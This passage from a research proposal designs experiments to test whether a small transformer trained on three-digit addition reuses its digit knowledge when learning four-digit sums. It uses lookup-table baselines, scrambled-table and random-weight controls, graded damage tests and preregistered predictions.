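or 0.45% of random sums. One example is 1349 + 2655 = 4004. The upper window gives 134 + 265 = 399 and the lower one gives 349 + 655 = 1004, so the joined answer is 3004. For six-digit numbers, which need four windows, the failure rate is 1.35%.

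The expected score on four-digit sums is therefore 99.55%, less the adder's few errors on three-digit sums. This method needs no new examples, so its score would be a useful baseline for methods later in the experiment that do. But the score wouldn't show whether the adder had learned a rule or a table of answers, because both windows are ordinary three-digit sums and a stored table would get the same score.

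### Teaching the adder a fourth digit

In the main test, the researchers first retrain the adder with six places per number, because Xu and colleagues' format has only five. The training sums still have at most three digits, so the thousands places always contain 0. The researchers then fine-tune copies of the model on 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 four-digit sums and measure accuracy on new ones, for the whole answer and for each digit.

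Each fine-tuning run has two versions, one that can change all the weights and one that can change only four position embeddings: those of the two thousands digits in the input, and those of the two positions from which the model writes the thousands and ten-thousands digits of the answer. Each embedding has 48 entries, so the second version trains 192 of the model's roughly 85,000 weights. This might be enough if the adder has one digit rule and only needs to apply it to the new digits. It might also be enough if the adder has three tables and the new embeddings can redirect the hundreds table to the new digits. That would also count as reuse, since the model would be applying facts it had already learned to a new position.

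The version with frozen layers needs a control in which those layers are random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings and readouts of transformers and left the other layers at their random starting values. These models added 10-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when their vectors had 1,024 entries, but with only 26.6% accuracy when they had 16. The 192 numbers in the proposed test make success with random layers much less likely, but success with the frozen layers would still not prove that they had learned anything unless random layers failed the same test.

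Fine-tuning only on longer sums can also make a model forget how to add shorter numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) took models that could add three-digit numbers and fine-tuned them only on four-digit sums. Models that wrote answers in the normal digit order completely lost the ability to add shorter numbers, while models that wrote the digits in reverse lost only part of it. The proposed test should therefore include the original 10,000 three-digit sums in every model's fine-tuning data.

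The adder then competes with three other models of the same size:

- One starts from random weights.
- One has learned to copy the first number, in the same format.
- One has learned scrambled digit tables.

With the scrambled tables, the answer digit and carry at each place still depend on the two digits and the incoming carry, as in addition, but they come from a random table that differs from place to place. For example, 9 and 5 might give "write 2, carry 0" in the tens and "write 7, carry 1" in the hundreds. A model that masters this task has learned which digits to use and how to pass a carry along, but it has learned no addition facts and no rule that holds across places. If the adder needs as many four-digit sums as this model, its knowledge of addition did not reduce the amount of data it needed.

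The model with random weights is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because it sees the same three-digit sums as the others and can learn addition and the new place together, without first learning to ignore the thousands. It should also get as many extra training steps as the adder had beforehand. Otherwise the comparison would mix a saving in examples with a saving in training time.

Earlier results show that the choice of control matters. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on simple generated data and then on arithmetic. Models that had first learned to copy got 54.7% of the digits right on five-digit sums, compared with 59.1% for models that started from random weights. On 10-digit sums written backwards, the figures were 42.7% and 76.4%. A copying model may be a weak control. But models that had first learned strings of nested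 brackets, with 16 bracket types, got 87.8% on the five-digit sums, although brackets contain no arithmetic. This is the best evidence for the generic hypothesis, and a reason to add a bracket-trained model to the controls and require the adder to beat the best control rather than the average.

### How many examples a lookup table needs

The number of four-digit sums that a pure lookup learner would need can be calculated in advance. The thousands digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. If the sums are random pairs of numbers below 10,000, the combinations are almost equally likely. The expected number of sums needed to see all of them is

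200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 1,176,

or about 1,200. If both numbers must have a nonzero thousands digit, only 162 combinations remain and the figure falls to about 920.

A learner that knows only the combinations it has seen would improve gradually. After N sums, the expected share of combinations it has seen is 1 − (199/200)^N:

| Four-digit sums | Expected accuracy on the thousands digit |
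|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 30 | 14% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 300 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

It would pass 95% after about 600 sums. Lucky guesses would raise the early figures slightly.

The calculation assumes that the learner can identify which digits matter, and some evidence suggests that small transformers trained on addition can. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tested models that add three-digit numbers and write the answer in reverse. The test replaced the first two output digits with random wrong ones. The next digit was still correct 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. These models seem to take each column's digits from the input and use the answer so far only to work out the carry.

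Learning from fewer than 1,200 examples would not be enough to show reuse, because the addition table has a simple pattern. Every entry is a row value plus a column value, so 19 well-chosen entries of a 10 × 10 table determine the other 81. A learner that found this pattern might need only a few dozen new examples, even if it reused nothing it had learned at other places.

For this reason, the fine-tuning set should leave out every sum in which any of, say, 20 of the 200 combinations occurs in the thousands place, while still including every answer digit there. The researchers would then test the model on the omitted sums. A lookup learner could only guess, but an adder with one digit rule should do as well as on any other sum, since it has seen combinations such as 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens and hundreds. The scrambled-table model would show how much of this success is possible from the pattern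 in the new examples alone.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) offers a precedent for this kind of scoring. A transformer with about 180,000 parameters learned to apply two operations in a row to small integers, with one of the 49 possible pairs of operations missing from training. Three simpler methods were tested on the missing pair: a nearest-neighbour method and a small ordinary network both scored 0%, and kernel regression scored at most 18.2%. The transformer did better than all three on each of the four missing pairs that the study analysed in detail. Fitting the same simple methods to the thousands column would show how accurate interpolation between known combinations can be.

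### What a few long examples have achieved

The nearest published evidence comes from Jelassi and colleagues, who added a few long examples to the training set from the start, a method they call priming. They tested it on multiplication by three-digit numbers. Without priming, their models scored zero when the other number was longer than the five digits seen in training. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit number, accuracy was close to 100% on both five-digit and 35-digit numbers. Fewer than 25 such examples did not have this effect.

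Fine-tuning a model already trained on short multiplication took 1,000 long examples, 20 times as many as training on both lengths together, and the model could no longer multiply the short numbers. If addition behaves the same way, the benefit of reuse in the main test could be negative.

The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 for 1,000 training examples to 100 for 100,000. It also depended on the target length, and 10 were enough for six-digit numbers. Models with absolute position encodings, like the adder's, needed ten times as many long examples. However, an "example" seems to mean one fixed long number. The paper describes redrawing the second factor during training, so the model may have seen each long number in many different products. This makes the counts hard to compare with the 10 to 1,000 complete sums in the proposed test.

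Priming also did not teach models a rule that works for all lengths. Models primed with 35-digit numbers did not learn any other new length, and models primed only with even lengths failed on odd ones. Jelassi and colleagues reached over 95% accuracy on every length from 6 to 35 only by including all of those lengths in the priming set, with 500 examples in total.

Later results vary widely. *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026) applied priming to a physics problem in which the model must identify the simpler theories that make up a larger one. The test theories had a higher central charge, which roughly measures a theory's size, than those in training. Accuracy was 82.9% without priming, 84.7% with 30 added examples and 85.4% with 300. It reached about 97% only with around 30,000 added examples, or 1% of the training set.

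For addition, the lookup calculation helps to interpret the study that came closest to the main test, *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*. Its models knew three-digit sums and had to learn three new places at once. Suppose that its six-digit sums stay below a million, as its three-digit sums stay below 1,000. A lookup learner would then get all three new digits right in about 10% of sums after 100 examples, and about 84% after 500. The measured results were:

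| Model | Six-digit sums in training | Lookup learner | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, primed from the start | 100 | 10% | 93% |
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 500 | 84% | 94% |
| Decoder, primed from the start | 500 | 84% | 59% |

The primed encoder can't have learned three separate tables from 100 examples. It must have used the three-digit sums, or the simple pattern of the addition table, to fill in the rest. The fine-tuned encoder beat the lookup figure by less, but it needed only 50 weight updates. The decoder, which has the same type of architecture as the three-digit adder, did worse than a lookup learner would have done, so its result is not evidence of a shared rule.

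*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, which also used decoders, found that models writing the answer backwards needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn each additional digit. That is no better than a lookup table. The study also found that, among models fine-tuned on four-digit sums from different starting points, including random weights, those that had learned three-digit sums in the same format learned fastest. But speed here was measured in training steps, not examples, and there was no control trained on a different task.

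Henry and colleagues give a theoretical reason why long examples can be so valuable. Their bound on the error for long inputs is proportional to

1 / (N · a(K)),

where N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. The factor a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with a chance of 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols and C is the length at which every relevant behaviour can appear. With s = 2 and C = 15, a(K) is 1 in 32,768 for strings of length 15 and 57% for strings of length 30. Doubling the length would then reduce the number of strings needed almost 19,000 times. This idealized bound can't predict how many sums an adder needs, but it suggests that a few examples help most when they show something that short ones can't, such as a nonzero thousands digit.

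### Damaging the digit table in steps

If the adder's digit facts cause the saving, damaging some of them should reduce it. A graded test, like the one that varied the redundancy of attention in vision transformers, could show whether the saving shrinks as the damage grows.

Jiang and colleagues tried a simple form of this by adding random noise to pretrained weights before training on the new task. For each task they used the pretraining that had helped most. The average accuracies over ten random starts were:

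| Noise added to the weights | Finding an item in a list | Five-digit sums | Ten-digit sums, written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.10 | 32.9% | 56.4% | 83.6% |
| Random weights instead | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% |

The benefit fell steadily on the first two tasks but fluctuated on the third, where results differed greatly between random starts. Noise also damages everything in a model at once, so a decline shows that the exact weights matter but not which knowledge they hold.

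A more specific method is to randomize part of the training task. The researchers would train five adders, with random answers for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 200 digit combinations. These random answers would differ at each digit place, while the remaining combinations would follow ordinary addition. The 0% model is the original adder, and the 100% model is the scrambled-table control. All five have the same format and training time, and each should master its own task before fine-tuning starts.

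After fine-tuning a model on correct four-digit sums, the researchers would compare how soon that same model learns two groups of combinations. Suppose that 4 + 4 + 1 had its correct answer in the damaged task and 3 + 5 + 1 did not. If the adder applies old facts in the new position, it should learn 4 + 4 + 1 in the thousands place sooner than 3 + 5 + 1. General benefits of pretraining would apply equally to both groups, so they couldn't explain a difference. The researchers should vary which combinations they damage between runs, in case some are easier to learn than others.

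### Longer numbers and long carries

A model could learn the fourth digit quickly by learning something that works only for that digit. The next step is therefore to train the same model on five-digit sums, then six-digit sums, and count how many examples it needs each time. It should need few examples for each new digit if it uses one rule for all of them, but about 600 to reach 95% accuracy on each if it builds a new table every time.

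The researchers should also test the adder on five-digit sums before training it on any. If it uses absolute positions, they would learn little from a failure, because the ten-thousands places would have held only 0 until then. The test would be more informative with a suitable relative encoding.

Sums with long carries would allow a different check. The fine-tuning data would exclude the 0.45% of sums on which the window method fails, such as 1349 + 2655, and a separate test set would contain only sums of this kind. In five- and six-digit sums, the carry can run through even more columns.

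Earlier results disagree on how hard carries are for transformers. Jelassi and colleagues found that nearly all of one model's errors on 20-digit sums involved several carries. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* found that carries were not a major obstacle for decoders that wrote the answer backwards and marked each digit's place with a label. Those models trained on randomly chosen sums, without extra examples of long carries. The proposed adder also writes the answer backwards, so failure on long carries would be evidence that it hasn't learned a general rule. Success would be only weak evidence that it has, because a model with a separate table for each place could also recover each carry from the digit it has just written.

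### Random starts and predictions

The experiment needs many repetitions because results can vary widely between random starts. When Jiang and colleagues tested sums written backwards, the standard deviation across starts was often above 20 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20 and ten starts for each model, the 95% interval for the difference between two averages extends about 17.5 points either side, which is too wide to detect most plausible effects. With 100 starts for each model, it extends about 5.5 points either side, and the adder is small enough to make that many starts practical. Each start should include new pretraining as well as new fine-tuning, since two adders with the same accuracy may have learned different procedures.

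The researchers should publish their predictions before training the models. The main measure could be the number of four-digit sums a model needs to reach 95% accuracy on the thousands digit. They could count the one-rule hypothesis as supported only if the adder needs at most a quarter as many sums as the best control. The exact threshold matters less than fixing it in advance. They should also decide in advance on the tuning budget for each model and how to treat runs that never reach 95%.

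The hypotheses can also be partly right. An adder might share its digit facts between places and still save no examples, because it first has to unlearn its habit of ignoring the thousands. In that case, the damage test would show a difference between intact and damaged combinations, while the main test would show no benefit. The table gives the clearest prediction of each hypothesis:

| Test | One digit rule | A table for each place | Generic pretraining |
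|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows, no training | About 99.55% | About 99.55% | About 99.55% |
| Training only the new position embeddings | 95% within about 100 sums | Still low after 1,000 sums | No better than the other pretrained models |
| Training all weights | At most a quarter as many sums as the best control | About 600 sums for 95%, similar to the scrambled-table model | Fewer sums than random weights, but as many as the other pretrained models |
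| Combinations left out of fine-tuning | As accurate as on other sums | Close to guessing | No better than the other pretrained models |
| Damaged digit tables | Intact combinations learned sooner, and less benefit with more damage | No difference between combinations | No difference between combinations |
| Fifth and sixth digits | Few new sums for each digit | About 600 new sums for each digit | As many sums as the other pretrained models |
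| Long carries left out of fine-tuning | Correct | Correct or wrong, depending on how the model passes carries | No better than the other pretrained models |
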